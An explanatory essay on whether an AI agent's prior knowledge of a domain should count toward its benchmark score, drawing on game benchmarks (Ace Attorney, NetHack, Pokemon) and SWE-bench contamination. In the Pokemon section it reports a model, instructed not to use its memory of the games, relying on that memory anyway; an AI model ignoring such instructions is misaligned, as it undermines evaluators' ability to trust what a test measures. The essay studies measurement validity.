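# Whether prior domain knowledge should count as part of an AI agent's capability

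## What an agent's score can mean when the agent already knows the domain

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by repeatedly taking an action and reading the result. Researchers test agents by having them play a video game, run a simulated business or repair software, and they record what the agent achieved, such as the depth it reached in a dungeon, the money it made or the number of bugs it fixed. These are outcome scores, which measure the result and not how the agent reached it. Language models learn from huge collections of text that include game guides, business textbooks and the source code of popular software, so an agent often knows a good deal about a test before starting it. Some researchers think this knowledge contaminates the score, while others count it as part of what the agent can do because knowledge is valuable in paid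 work.

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tests language models on six well-known games. One is *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom video game in which the player, a defence lawyer, questions witnesses and presents evidence that contradicts their testimony. In the suite's study of contamination, OpenAI's model o3 scored 23 on this game, the second-best result of eleven models. The model may have worked the cases out by keeping track of hundreds of lines of dialogue and noticing which statement conflicted with which exhibit. Or it may have recalled the answers from transcripts of the game, which fans have posted online and which may well have been in its training data. The score alone doesn't show which it did.

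To check whether models were relying on memory of the script, the suite's designers asked each one to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases, then measured how closely the results resembled the real script. Models that came closer to the script also tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This suggests that models used the script in play but doesn't prove it. A stronger model tends both to remember more and to reason better, so closeness to the script and scores could rise together even if no model used the script. Reproducing the script closely also wasn't enough to score well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reproduced it about as well as OpenAI's o1 did, but scored 6 where o1 scored 26.

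### Four kinds of prior knowledge

"Prior knowledge" covers several things that affect a score in different ways. The narrowest is *test-specific memory*, meaning answers, maps or move sequences from the test itself, stored during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a clear case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. The original human repairs are public. Given only the ID of one task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the human repair word for word, including line numbers.

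*Domain knowledge* consists of documented facts and strategies of a field or game that hold beyond the test instance. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, a brick marked "?" may contain a mushroom, and an agent can use that fact on levels it has never seen.

*General priors* are assumptions that hold across domains. An agent that has never read about vending machines can still expect to sell fewer drinks if it doubles the price.

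The last kind is *local context*, knowledge of one codebase, client or workplace. For example, a team may leave a clumsy function alone because the payroll run depends on it. Such facts are usually unpublished, so training cannot supply them, and the agent has to learn them on the job from files, messages or colleagues.

Domain knowledge is sometimes hard to distinguish from test-specific memory. A chess player who has studied an opening has domain knowledge, but if a test presents a position from that opening and asks for the best move, the same study works as test-specific memory. The difference depends on how much of the test the player can answer from memory alone.

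### Constructs and contamination

A test's construct is the property its designers mean it to measure. They can define it as broadly as "planning" or as narrowly as "playing *Super Mario Bros.*", but the score is always only evidence about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark targets. The idea comes from psychological testing, where people needed tests for properties, such as personality, that nobody can check directly.

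AI benchmark papers often report scores without establishing what they measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but close to half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, widened the concept of validity to include how people use a score as well as what the score means. This is helpful here because the same score can be good evidence for a firm choosing an agent for its accounts department but poor evidence for a forecaster estimating what agents will do in five years.

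Contamination, then, is a score raised by training exposure *that the test's intended construct excludes*. Without that last condition, the definition would be too broad. Bean and colleagues warn that a model's memory of partial answers, or of "closely-related information", can undermine a test just as memory of the items themselves can, and "closely-related information" could include a medical degree. They do restrict the warning to cases where the way the model reached its answer matters as much as the answer. Their advice on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, also depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the target is reasoning, they suggest letting the model answer with an expression and having a computer evaluate it, so that arithmetic slips don't count. That change wouldn't suit a test of arithmetic, because it would remove the skill being measured.

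The same fact can therefore be cheating in one test and skill in another, and a SWE-bench Verified task gives a clear example. The task concerns Django, a framework for building websites, and its hidden tests require a new parameter named `edit_only` that the bug report does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and in its written reasoning it recalled that the parameter was added around Django 4.1. OpenAI counted this among the first signs of contamination in its own models, because the task was one of 31 that it considered almost impossible to solve.

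If the test is meant to measure how well an agent repairs code from a description of the fault, OpenAI is right. The code in the task dates from before the parameter existed, so a programmer with only that code and that description could not have known the parameter's name. But a company hiring someone to maintain its Django website wants a programmer who already knows this sort of fact, and would think less of a candidate who had never read the release notes.

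| What the agent knows | Contamination in a test of | Skill in a test of |
|---|---|---|
| The layout of one *Super Mario Bros.* level | reacting to a level as it scrolls into view | finishing that level as fast as possible |
| A "?" brick may hold a mushroom | working out the rules of an unfamiliar game | playing *Super Mario Bros.* |
| `edit_only` arrived in Django 4.1 | repairing code from a bug report alone | maintaining Django websites |
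| The published repair for one bug | programming of almost any sort | recall |

Almost everyone wants test-specific memory (the bottom row) kept out of the score, because it is hard to think of a job where recalling a repair that somebody else merged years ago would be useful. The disagreement is about domain knowledge.

### Where one benchmark draws the line

Most benchmarks don't state which prior knowledge an agent may use. *LMGAME-BENCH* is useful because it does. It checks two of its six games for overlap with training data. For the other four (*Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*), it argues that the number of possible positions is so large that overlap is negligible. This argument addresses memorized positions but not memorized strategy, so it implicitly allows agents to use the advice on playing *Tetris* or *2048* that is widely available online.

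In *Super Mario Bros.*, the score is how far to the right Mario travels before he dies. A model that remembers the level could know what lies beyond the edge of the screen, so the designers shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to restore the order, fifteen times each. The most accurate, o3, got about 31% on their accuracy measure, against 9% for random ordering. They said they would disregard knowledge about things already in view, such as the "?" brick and its mushroom, because, they argued, it does not help to predict the sequence of frames.

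That reason is not quite sufficient. A mushroom lets Mario survive a hit, so an agent that knows this may well get further, and the score is distance. Leaving the fact in still makes sense as a decision about what to measure. The designers wanted to measure perception, spatial reasoning and planning in a famous game, and nobody objects when a human player knows about mushrooms. Somebody who wanted to test whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game from nothing would have to set a different limit on prior knowledge, and probably wouldn't use *Super Mario Bros.* at all. OpenAI's complaint about `edit_only` resembles the worry about future frames, because in both cases the model has information about what comes next that the situation in the test does not supply.

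The checks are weaker than their summary suggests. Models that ordered the *Mario* frames better did tend to rank higher in the game, with a correlation of magnitude 0.71, but the designers set this aside because it was not statistically significant. With six models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.81 to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the check could easily have missed a sizeable effect. The check also measures more than memory, since a model that processes images well can order frames by following the scenery. A further check, on written descriptions of the level, gives stronger evidence of little memorization. o3's description resembled the real opening level less than the real descriptions of the first and second levels resemble each other.

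For *Ace Attorney*, the designers tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. They replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", paraphrased the key contradictions, told the models to forget what they knew of the game, and required explicit reasoning for every action. Among the six models in this part of the study, the correlation between script similarity and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The designers say the correlation disappeared. It was no longer statistically significant, but 0.62 is still large, and a correlation can easily lose significance when there are only six models. They also report that a grader's marks for reasoning quality closely tracked the new ranking, but the grader was o3, which was also one of the models tested. The masking probably did reduce the help that models got from the script, but how much help remained is unknown.

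### The two positions

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes the strongest case for keeping prior knowledge out of the score. It defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, and argues that developers can reach any level of skill by supplying unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. In its thought experiment, a program stores a vast lookup table of game situations, each with a good move, and responds to any new situation by finding the nearest entry. Given enough recorded play, the program could master any video game. Adding entries would raise its score without improving its ability to handle a different game.

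People find this hard to accept because skill in humans is a sign of a general ability to learn. A person who plays chess well must have learned it within a limited lifetime, using a general-purpose mind, and could presumably have learned other things the same way. If a machine reaches the same level by another route, its skill doesn't show that it could learn other things too. Chollet's example from the time is OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game *Dota 2*. After 45,000 years' worth of play, it beat top human players, but within days of its release to the public, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

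OpenAI Five is an old system with a very different design from today's language models, so more recent evidence is welcome. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules of the game fixed and varied how familiar the position was. They used 500 positions of each of three types:

- positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
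- positions reached by twenty random legal half-moves from the start, with any that appear in the database thrown out
- boards with both kings and up to ten random pieces a side scattered over random squares

Each model had to name the strongest move, and a chess engine measured how much worse that move was than the best one. The models played worse with each step away from familiar positions. On the scattered boards, models with little or no reasoning effort did no better than a program that picks legal moves at random.

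A human expert would presumably play worse on a scattered board too, so the drop in quality could partly reflect how odd such boards are. That explains the illegal moves less well, because their rate rose sharply as positions became less familiar even though the rules are the same on every board. Pleiss and colleagues regard this rise as their most robust evidence. However, they ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash only at the lowest reasoning settings available, and GPT-5 at minimal and moderate effort. Extra reasoning improved play, but with less benefit per unit of reasoning where familiarity was low. The study is therefore mostly about models that reason little before answering, and newer models at full effort may do a good deal better.

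The opposing position is that a score should predict how well an agent will do the work people want it for, so prior knowledge should count. Employers hire human experts for what they know. A client reasonably picks a tax lawyer because he knows the tax code, and without that knowledge he would be only a bright novice. Similarly, an agent that has absorbed everything published on accounting has a real advantage at accounting. It will have the same advantage when it works on a client's books, so a test that removes it will predict the agent's performance on that work less well.

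Chollet concedes the core of this position, writing that performance on a task is a "perfectly appropriate and effective measure of success" if and only if handling that task as specified is the whole aim. The position also allows for excluding leaked answers. OpenAI points to GDPval, a test for which experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. A model is unlikely to have seen those tasks in training, but everything it has learned about the profession still counts. Knowledge alone also doesn't guarantee good results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce much of the *Ace Attorney* script and still played badly, so an agent that does use what it has read to play well is showing some kind of skill.

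The surgeon analogy relies on expertise being evidence of an ability to learn, which doesn't hold for models. Human training is slow and expensive, so a person's expertise also shows that they can learn, and employers quietly rely on this when the job changes. A model's expertise doesn't show the same thing. This doesn't matter to an employer with a fixed, well-documented job, but an employer whose job will look different next year also needs to know whether the model can learn, which a good interview with a person would normally reveal. Chollet's argument establishes that skill is poor evidence of adaptation, meaning the ability to learn the rules of an unfamiliar situation from experience in it and act well on them. It does not establish that most work calls for adaptation, which depends on the tasks.

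### An invented example with two agents

Suppose a company must choose between two agents and has tested both in a documented domain and an unfamiliar one. The numbers are made up.

| | Documented domain | Unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 30 |
| Agent B | 60 | 55 |

Let *w* be the share of the company's future tasks that fall in documented domains. The average score to expect from each agent is then:

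- Agent A: 80*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 50*w*
- Agent B: 60*w* + 55(1 − *w*) = 55 + 5*w*

A scores higher than B when 30 + 50*w* > 55 + 5*w*, which means *w* must be above 25/45, or about 56%. If 80% of the work is documented, A leads by 70 to 59. If 40% is, B leads by 57 to 50. A benchmark that reports a plain average of the two domains in effect sets *w* at one half, whether or not its designers considered the weighting, and puts B slightly ahead.

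For a known mix of tasks, this settles the choice without anyone having to decide whether A's knowledge counts as capability. It assumes that a point is worth the same in both domains, that the test scores carry over to the real tasks, and that the company must pick one agent. If the company can tell the two kinds of task apart in advance, it will do better by giving the documented ones to A and the rest to B than by using either agent alone.

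The calculation assumes that A would also score 80 on new tasks in the same domain. If A earned its 80 through domain knowledge, it should do about as well on those tasks. But if 15 of the points came from memory of the specific test, A would score 65 on new tasks, and the break-even share would rise from 56% to 83%. If 20 points came from memory, A would never be the better choice. So even a buyer who cares only about results needs to know which kind of knowledge produced them, and the table of scores doesn't show this.

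*w* also changes over time. Once people start writing about a new domain, the next round of training can include that writing, and tasks that were unfamiliar become documented. Conversely, if companies hand over the well-documented work to agents first, the remaining tasks will be less documented. Many tasks also don't fit on either side of the split. Fixing a fault in a firm's payroll system requires Python, which is about as thoroughly documented as anything on the web, but it also requires knowledge specific to the firm, such as why a clumsy function has to stay as it is.

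## NetHack: agents that know the game and still play it badly

*NetHack* is a dungeon-exploration game from 1987, displayed in letters and symbols. The player descends through more than 50 levels, fighting monsters and gathering equipment, to find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon every time, and death is permanent, so one mistake can end a run of many hours. People take years to master it, even with decades of published guides and the detailed NetHack Wiki.

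A language model has very probably read guides to *NetHack* in training, but it can't have memorized the dungeon it is about to enter, because the game hasn't generated it yet. Its score can therefore reflect domain knowledge but almost no memory of the specific test.

### How BALROG measured play and knowledge

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) tested language models on six games, of which *NetHack* was the hardest. At each step the model got a description of its surroundings, a map made of text characters, and its last 16 observations, and it replied with one action. It had no tools and nowhere to keep notes.

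*NetHack* awards points, but winning scores range from a few hundred thousand to several million, so Paglieri and colleagues built a different measure from records of human games. For each dungeon level and each experience level (the character's rank, which rises mainly through killing monsters), they calculated how often players who reached it went on to win. An agent's score is the higher of the probabilities for the dungeon level and the experience level it reached. A game that ends where it started scores 0%, and a win scores 100%.

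A score of 2% means the agent reached a point from which humans won about 2% of their games. It doesn't mean the agent finished 2% of the game or had a 2% chance of winning. People who reach a deep level have usually prepared for it, whereas an agent can get the same score by running down the stairs with poor equipment, even if it dies soon after.

Of the thirteen models tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with a mean score of 1.57% over five games. GPT-4o averaged 0.37%, and seven models scored zero.

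Paglieri and colleagues gave seven of the models a five-question questionnaire in a separate conversation to find out whether they lacked knowledge of the game. The questions cover mistakes that beginners make, such as eating rotten food, overeating, or climbing the stairs on the first level, which takes the character out of the dungeon and ends the game. The researchers marked the answers by hand, then checked whether each model avoided the same mistakes in play.

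The clearest result involved rotten food, which can cause blindness, hallucinations or death. All seven models recognized, at least in part, that a player should avoid it, but five ate it anyway. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing" gap, in which an agent states a fact correctly when asked but does not act on it.

The stairs are weaker evidence for the gap between knowledge and play. Six of the seven models walked out of the dungeon, but four of those six had drawn the wrong conclusion when asked about it, so ignorance could explain those four exits. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the reverse pattern with overeating, getting the question wrong but avoiding the mistake in play.

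Even with rotten food, some of the gap may come from how the test presents the game. The questionnaire mentions the danger, but the game doesn't show a corpse's age. The player has to remember when the monster died, and an agent that sees only its last 16 observations may no longer have that information. It would then know the rule but be unable to tell that it applied. This can't be the whole explanation, because models also died from overeating when their prompt included advice against it.

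### Results since 2024

Scores have risen a good deal since then, but the published figures measure different things. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) lists mean scores from BALROG's public leaderboard next to those of its own agent. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) gives the best single games on that leaderboard and also reports tests of coding agents that play five games in a row. The 12.56% for GPT-5.2 comes from a Vaguely Aligned blog post cited in *PRO-LONG*. The post describes Glyphbox, a harness (the software around a model that supplies observations, memory and tools) made specifically for *NetHack*.

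| Model | Harness | Progression | Type of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | BALROG standard | 1.57% | mean | Paglieri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BALROG leaderboard | 1.7% | mean | Wu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | BALROG leaderboard | 2.0% | mean | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking | BALROG leaderboard | 2.6% | mean | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BALROG leaderboard | 6.8% | mean | Wu and colleagues |
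| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox | 12.56% | best of 37 games | Fox and colleagues, from a blog |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG leaderboard | 20.61% | best of 5 games | Fox and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 | Codex, without a full log | 13.5% | best of 5 linked games, averaged over repeats | Fox and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 | Codex, with a full log | 24.5% | best of 5 linked games, averaged over repeats | Fox and colleagues |

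GPT-6 Astra's 20.61% is its best result from several games, while o1-preview's 1.57% is a mean, so the two figures don't show that play improved thirteenfold. In a game with permanent death, the best result can be far higher than the mean. The means are also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's 6.8% has a standard error of 3.2 points, which may be why it ranks above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, GPT-6 Astra's best game reached a point from which about one in five human games ended in victory, and nothing in BALROG's first results came close to that. It is fair to say that the models of 2024 played badly, but the strongest models of late 2026 do so only by the standard of people who finish the game.

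Changing the harness can raise the score without changing the model that chooses the moves. Wu and colleagues let Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that is small by current standards, keep notes in files, and it scored 0.42%. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 read records of complete games and rewrite the agent's code, prompts and file formats. In one case, it found thousands of duplicate coordinates in the agent's map file and introduced a format that removed them. These revisions raised the score to 1.57%, and training a second copy of the model to handle the notes raised it to 1.85%, about level with Claude Opus 4.5 on the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues credit better memory management, which is plausible, but Opus 4.6 presumably knows *NetHack* better than the small model does, and some of its knowledge may have entered the prompts it rewrote.

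Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, changed the available actions instead. Their agents chose either single commands, such as one step north, or coded skills, such as `explore`, `fight_melee` and `emergency_escape`. Across 14 models, average progression was 0.69% with single commands and 1.98% with the 78 skills. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of games with single commands and in 84% with skills.

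GPT-5 had read the same guides in both conditions, so a lack of facts can't explain why it did so much worse with single commands. But the coded skills also contain knowledge, because someone who understood the game decided what a sensible escape looks like and wrote it as a procedure. The experiment therefore shows that expertise about *NetHack* helps a lot once it is in a form the agent can carry out.

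When BALROG appeared, the best artificial *NetHack* player was still a program of hand-written rules. Its programmers had put what they knew about the game into those rules, so the program did not have to learn it. Chollet would not see this skill as evidence that the program could learn other games, but its performance suggests that knowledge of *NetHack* helps in playing it.

### What a low score says about knowledge

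BALROG's results show that knowing facts about *NetHack* is not sufficient for playing it well. But BALROG included no comparable agent that was ignorant of the game, so its results don't show whether the knowledge contributed to the models' scores or whether those scores reflect only planning and adaptation. GPT-4o scored 0.37%, and if it had never read about *NetHack*, it might have scored zero or the same.

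Researchers have used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train programs to play *NetHack* with no prior knowledge, and Paglieri and colleagues note that such programs struggle badly. But these programs differ from a language model in almost every other way too. For example, they can't read the game's messages as English, so we can't infer from their difficulties how much the guides help a model that can.

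A fair comparison would hold the model and harness fixed and change only the knowledge. The cleanest method would be to train the same model twice, once without any text about *NetHack*, but this would be extremely expensive for a large model. A cheaper method would be to give every monster and item in the game an invented name, change which effects go with which items, and tell the agent that its knowledge of *NetHack* no longer applies. Any drop in score from the original game would estimate the knowledge's contribution. The estimate would be somewhat too high, since invented names also take away general priors, such as the expectation that a sword is for fighting. A version that kept the ordinary meanings of words but changed the facts found only in guides would help separate the effect of *NetHack* knowledge from that of general priors.

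Pasting pages of the NetHack Wiki into the prompt is easier still, but it only measures how much extra knowledge helps an agent already trained on a great deal of text. That effect could be close to zero even if the agent's existing knowledge were essential.

Researchers should also run the comparison with both a basic and a capable harness. Knowing that a certain wand kills a certain monster doesn't help an agent that dies before finding the wand. If agents could issue only single commands, informed and uninformed ones might both score near zero, and the effect of knowledge would appear only once they had coded skills or a usable memory.

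Five games per agent would not be enough either. o1-preview's mean over five games had a standard error of 0.40 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between games (0.40 × √5). If two agents both vary that much and play *n* games each, the difference between their means has a standard error of 0.9 × √(2/*n*). Each agent would need to play about 26 games for a half-point difference to be twice its standard error. Cupiał and colleagues averaged GPT-5's results over 32 games, so a test of this size is practical.

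### When the model that knows more plays worse

*FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 short browser adventure games, raises a similar problem of inference. The games are mostly mysteries, room escapes and the like, and the agent sees only the screen and acts by mouse and keyboard. To finish a story, it has to remember clues and use them hundreds of steps later. The thirteen people who tried the games finished them 97.1% of the time, in 26 minutes on average, while the agents struggled to complete a full story. Unlike *NetHack*, these games are the same each time, and the designers chose only games with a human walkthrough, so a model could have memorized the solutions.

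Suppose somebody asks two models ten questions about the content of these games. The first model answers three correctly and the second none, yet the second plays better. One reading is that contamination hardly matters here, because if the scores depended mainly on memory of the games, the first model should have scored higher.

The other reading is that the first model's knowledge did help, but the second model was enough better at something else, perhaps reading an unusual screen or clicking in the right place, to do better overall. The first model would then have done even worse without its knowledge, and a comparison between two different models can't rule that out. Comparing the first model's results on the games it knew with its results on the others, adjusted for difficulty, would be more informative.

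Ten questions would also be too few to show that the second model had no relevant knowledge. A model that could answer a fifth of all such questions would still get all ten wrong about 11% of the time.

### Shuffled dungeons and published guides

Much of what an agent learns about *NetHack* in training still applies when the game generates a new world for each game. Rotten food, for example, is dangerous in every dungeon. Wu and colleagues argue that the changing worlds make knowledge from training transfer poorly, which is right about maps but much too strong about everything else. BALROG's own prompt relies on such knowledge. Beside the command for writing on the floor, it gives the tip "Elbereth" without explaining that this word frightens many monsters away. A player who has read a guide will know what to do with the tip, but others will probably ignore it.

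The prior knowledge that still helps an agent's score after shuffling is mostly expertise that human players also get by reading. BALROG's measure is based on human games, many of them presumably played by people who had consulted the wiki. A test of skill at NetHack has no good reason to exclude such knowledge, as with the mushrooms in *Super Mario Bros.*

It does make a rising score harder to interpret. A newer model may plan better than an older one, or it may recall the guides more fully and at more useful moments, and progression would go up either way. Epoch AI, a research organisation, saw a similar pattern in *Earthborne Rangers*, a cooperative card game. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 because they started at a higher level, and Epoch saw no evidence that learning during play had improved. Either better planning or better recall could raise the starting level, so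 this doesn't settle what is happening in *NetHack*. Giving each new model a longer and harder version of BALROG's questionnaire would help separate the two explanations. If progression kept climbing while knowledge of the game stayed level, better recall would be an unlikely cause.

Fox and colleagues' linked games come closer to measuring learning directly. Their agent played five games in succession, and one version could search a log of everything that had happened so far. In the first game the log made only a modest difference. Over five games, the average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Luck accounts for part of any best-of-five score. But both versions had five attempts and used the same model, with the same guides in its training data, so the 11-point advantage must come mainly from the agent's access to its own experience.

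However, some of that experience may have been specific to one dungeon. All five games used the same seed, the number from which *NetHack* generates its world, so the log could hold maps of places the agent would visit again. If each game had used a different seed, the agent could have carried over only general lessons about *NetHack*, and an advantage from the log would have been stronger evidence of adaptation.

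## Pokémon: official games compared with fan-made ones

*Pokémon* is a series of role-playing games that began on Nintendo's Game Boy in 1996. The player explores a region, catches creatures and trains them to fight, and earns a badge from each of eight gym leaders before facing four expert trainers, called the Elite Four, and then a champion. The world of *Pokémon Red* is the same in every playthrough, unlike a *NetHack* dungeon, and fans have published walkthroughs of it for decades. A language model may have learned the route through the game from these walkthroughs, which is test-specific memory. It may also have learned domain knowledge from them, such as the fact that water attacks are strong against fire creatures.

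### The public playthroughs

In 2025, Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*. David Hershey, the employee who ran the project, said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. That model never finished the game. Joel Z, an engineer with no connection to Google, got Gemini 2.5 Pro through *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to *Red*, with what TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* called light developer intervention. Drew Breunig (2025) observed in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* that nearly the entire appendix of Google's Gemini 2.5 technical report is about playing Pokémon.

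Gemini 3 Pro later finished *Pokémon Crystal* in 17 days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, racing against it, earned only four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Claude models took longer to finish a game. Opus 4.5 was still playing *Red* in January 2026, and Opus 4.7 eventually beat it. Anthropic then announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, with a "minimal, vision-only harness" that provided raw screenshots but no maps or navigation aids.

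Observers had two reasons to doubt that finishing a game showed learning, and the first was the harness. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *GameBoyWorlds* that Gemini's harness read from the game's memory which squares a character could walk on, so the model didn't have to work this out from the picture. Joel Z also adjusted the harness during the run, which is one reason *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warns that the contest with Claude was "not a rigorous benchmark".

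A more recent case shows how much a harness can contribute. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reported that a program called Jev finished *Red* in September 2026. Jev picks from a list of options; it isn't a language model and can't read the screen. Claude Opus 5 monitored the game log and rewrote the options whenever Jev got stuck. The project's change log had 474 entries. In another developer's project, an early version that let Jev choose the buttons itself never left the first town. Jev and Fable 5 have the same outcome score because both finished the game, but much of the understanding of Pokémon must have been in Jev's options, just as much of the understanding of *NetHack* was in the coded skills.

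A vision-only harness does not remove the second doubt, which was about guides. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze tested Anthropic's claim in July 2026 with a harness that gave Fable 5 only a screenshot, the game's buttons and its own notes. In a single run, the model won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. But it wrote about "Oak's Parcel", an item the player has to fetch from the next town, in its notes 141 turns before the game mentioned it. It also noted which city to visit and whom to talk to.

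Fable 5 had instructions not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games but evidently relied on it anyway, which is a reason to doubt that the similar instruction in *LMGAME-BENCH*'s *Ace Attorney* study had much effect. The logs don't show how much the model's memory helped, though. The shopkeeper gives the parcel to anyone who enters the shop, so a player without a guide would have got it too, perhaps after some wandering.

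Parts of the same log look like learning. Fable 5 bumped into a ledge, searched along it for a gap, and wrote down that ledges can be crossed only downwards. According to qingze, it never struggled with a ledge again. But this rule is also in the guides, so the model may have been rediscovering something it had read. In a game this well documented, it is hard to find anything an agent could learn that wasn't already in its training data.

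### The quiz on official and fan-made games

Fan-made games can avoid this problem. Hobbyists make them by modifying an official game's code to change its maps, characters and story. *Pokémon Brown* is based on *Red*, and *Pokémon Prism* on *Crystal*. Both keep the controls and general look of the originals but have new regions and puzzles, and people have written far less about them.

Ashok and colleagues wrote 100 short-answer questions about each of the four games to test how much models knew about them. The questions cover facts a player needs to make progress, such as what triggers an event, which item opens a path or how two places connect. They leave out optional content, strategy and where to find wild creatures. One question about *Red* asks which item identifies the ghosts in Pokémon Tower (the Silph Scope), and one about *Prism* asks what the player must collect to light a fireplace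 (firewood).

Each model received one question at a time, with only the name of the game and no web search. The researchers marked the answers by hand as right, partially right or wrong, and counted only the fully right ones.

| Model | *Red* | *Crystal* | *Brown* | *Prism* | Both official games | Both fan-made games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 29% | 29% | 100% | 29% |
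| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 93% | 8% | 16% | 95% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 92% | 94% | 13% | 15% | 93% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 61% | 8% | 16% | 60.5% | 12% |

The percentages depend on who marks the answers. A language model that graded the same answers was much stricter than the human markers, giving Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 67% on *Red* where they gave 92%. The gap between official and fan-made games remains under the stricter marking, with GPT-5.6 Sol averaging 90.5% on the official games and 16% on the fan-made ones.

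The questions may also differ somewhat in difficulty. The ones about *Brown* came from a first-hand playthrough and notes on it, while the others came from walkthroughs, and the researchers didn't pair them one to one. Still, uneven difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of 71 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83 for Claude Opus 5, and the models clearly know much more about the official games.

The quiz mostly measures test-specific memory, because it asks about the route through one game. A few questions are more general. One about *Crystal* asks which move lets the player cross water, and the answer, Surf, is the same in many Pokémon games. A model playing *Brown* therefore can't use the route it memorized, but most of its domain knowledge still applies, including how battles work and what gyms are for. Some of that knowledge is wrong in *Brown*, because the game adds a "Wood" type and moves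 some existing creatures into it, which changes the attacks they are weak against.

### What happened when an agent played

Ashok and colleagues then had an agent play both kinds of game. The agent used Gemini 3.6 Flash and a harness that labelled what was on the screen, planned walking routes, and kept a map and a list of goals. The harness didn't read the game's memory. Its list of goals started with only the outline that the series makes explicit: getting a first Pokémon, winning eight badges and becoming champion.

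On the first frame of *Red*, the agent planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by trying to walk out of Pallet Town. Within 100 cycles of planning and acting, it had chosen a first Pokémon, beaten its rival, walked to the next town, picked up the parcel for Oak and returned to his laboratory. There its long-term memory failed, and it got stuck trying to choose a first Pokémon even though it already had one.

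In *Brown*, the player has to walk south to a neighbouring town to meet the professor. For its first 100 steps, the agent went in and out of houses in the starting town and talked to the people there, but never tried to leave. It then fell into a loop. The agent got a first Pokémon quickly in *Crystal* but never got one in *Prism*.

This comparison is better evidence than the quiz that knowledge affects play. The model and harness were the same in each game, and *Red* and *Brown* share a visual style, so trouble reading the screen can't easily explain the difference. The plan to meet Oak can only have come from training, because nothing on the first screen suggests it.

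But the two openings aren't equally hard. In *Red*, the professor appears as soon as the player tries to leave town, while in *Brown* the player has to travel to find him. Someone who had never heard of Pokémon would probably get a first creature sooner in *Red*. Ashok and colleagues also don't report repeated runs, and they didn't quiz Gemini 3.6 Flash, so its knowledge of the four games is unmeasured.

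Prior knowledge may even have hurt the agent in *Brown*. The professor's laboratory is in the starting town in both *Red* and *Crystal*, so an agent that expected the same in *Brown* would sensibly search the buildings there before going anywhere else. This would be negative transfer, where prior knowledge makes performance worse because it doesn't fit the situation. The agent's behaviour fits this explanation, but it also fits simple ignorance. The remedies differ, because an ignorant agent needs to explore more, while a misled one needs to notice sooner that its expectation is wrong.

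### Failures that have little to do with the route

The agent didn't finish an official game either. Ashok and colleagues measure progress in the fan-made games by ten milestones: getting the first Pokémon, earning each of the eight badges and beating the Elite Four. By that measure, the agent reached one milestone in *Red* and none in *Brown*. Such a small difference at the start is weak evidence about whether knowing the route gets an agent through the remaining nine.

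A separate part of *GameBoyWorlds* shows that agents often fail even when they don't need to know what comes next in the story. It consists of 500 short tasks in ten commercial Game Boy games, including *Red* and *Crystal*. Each task starts at a saved point and tells the agent exactly what to do, such as "Speak to Bill" or "Unlock the door". The agent has 75 steps, each normally one button press. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, completing 49.3% of the tasks.

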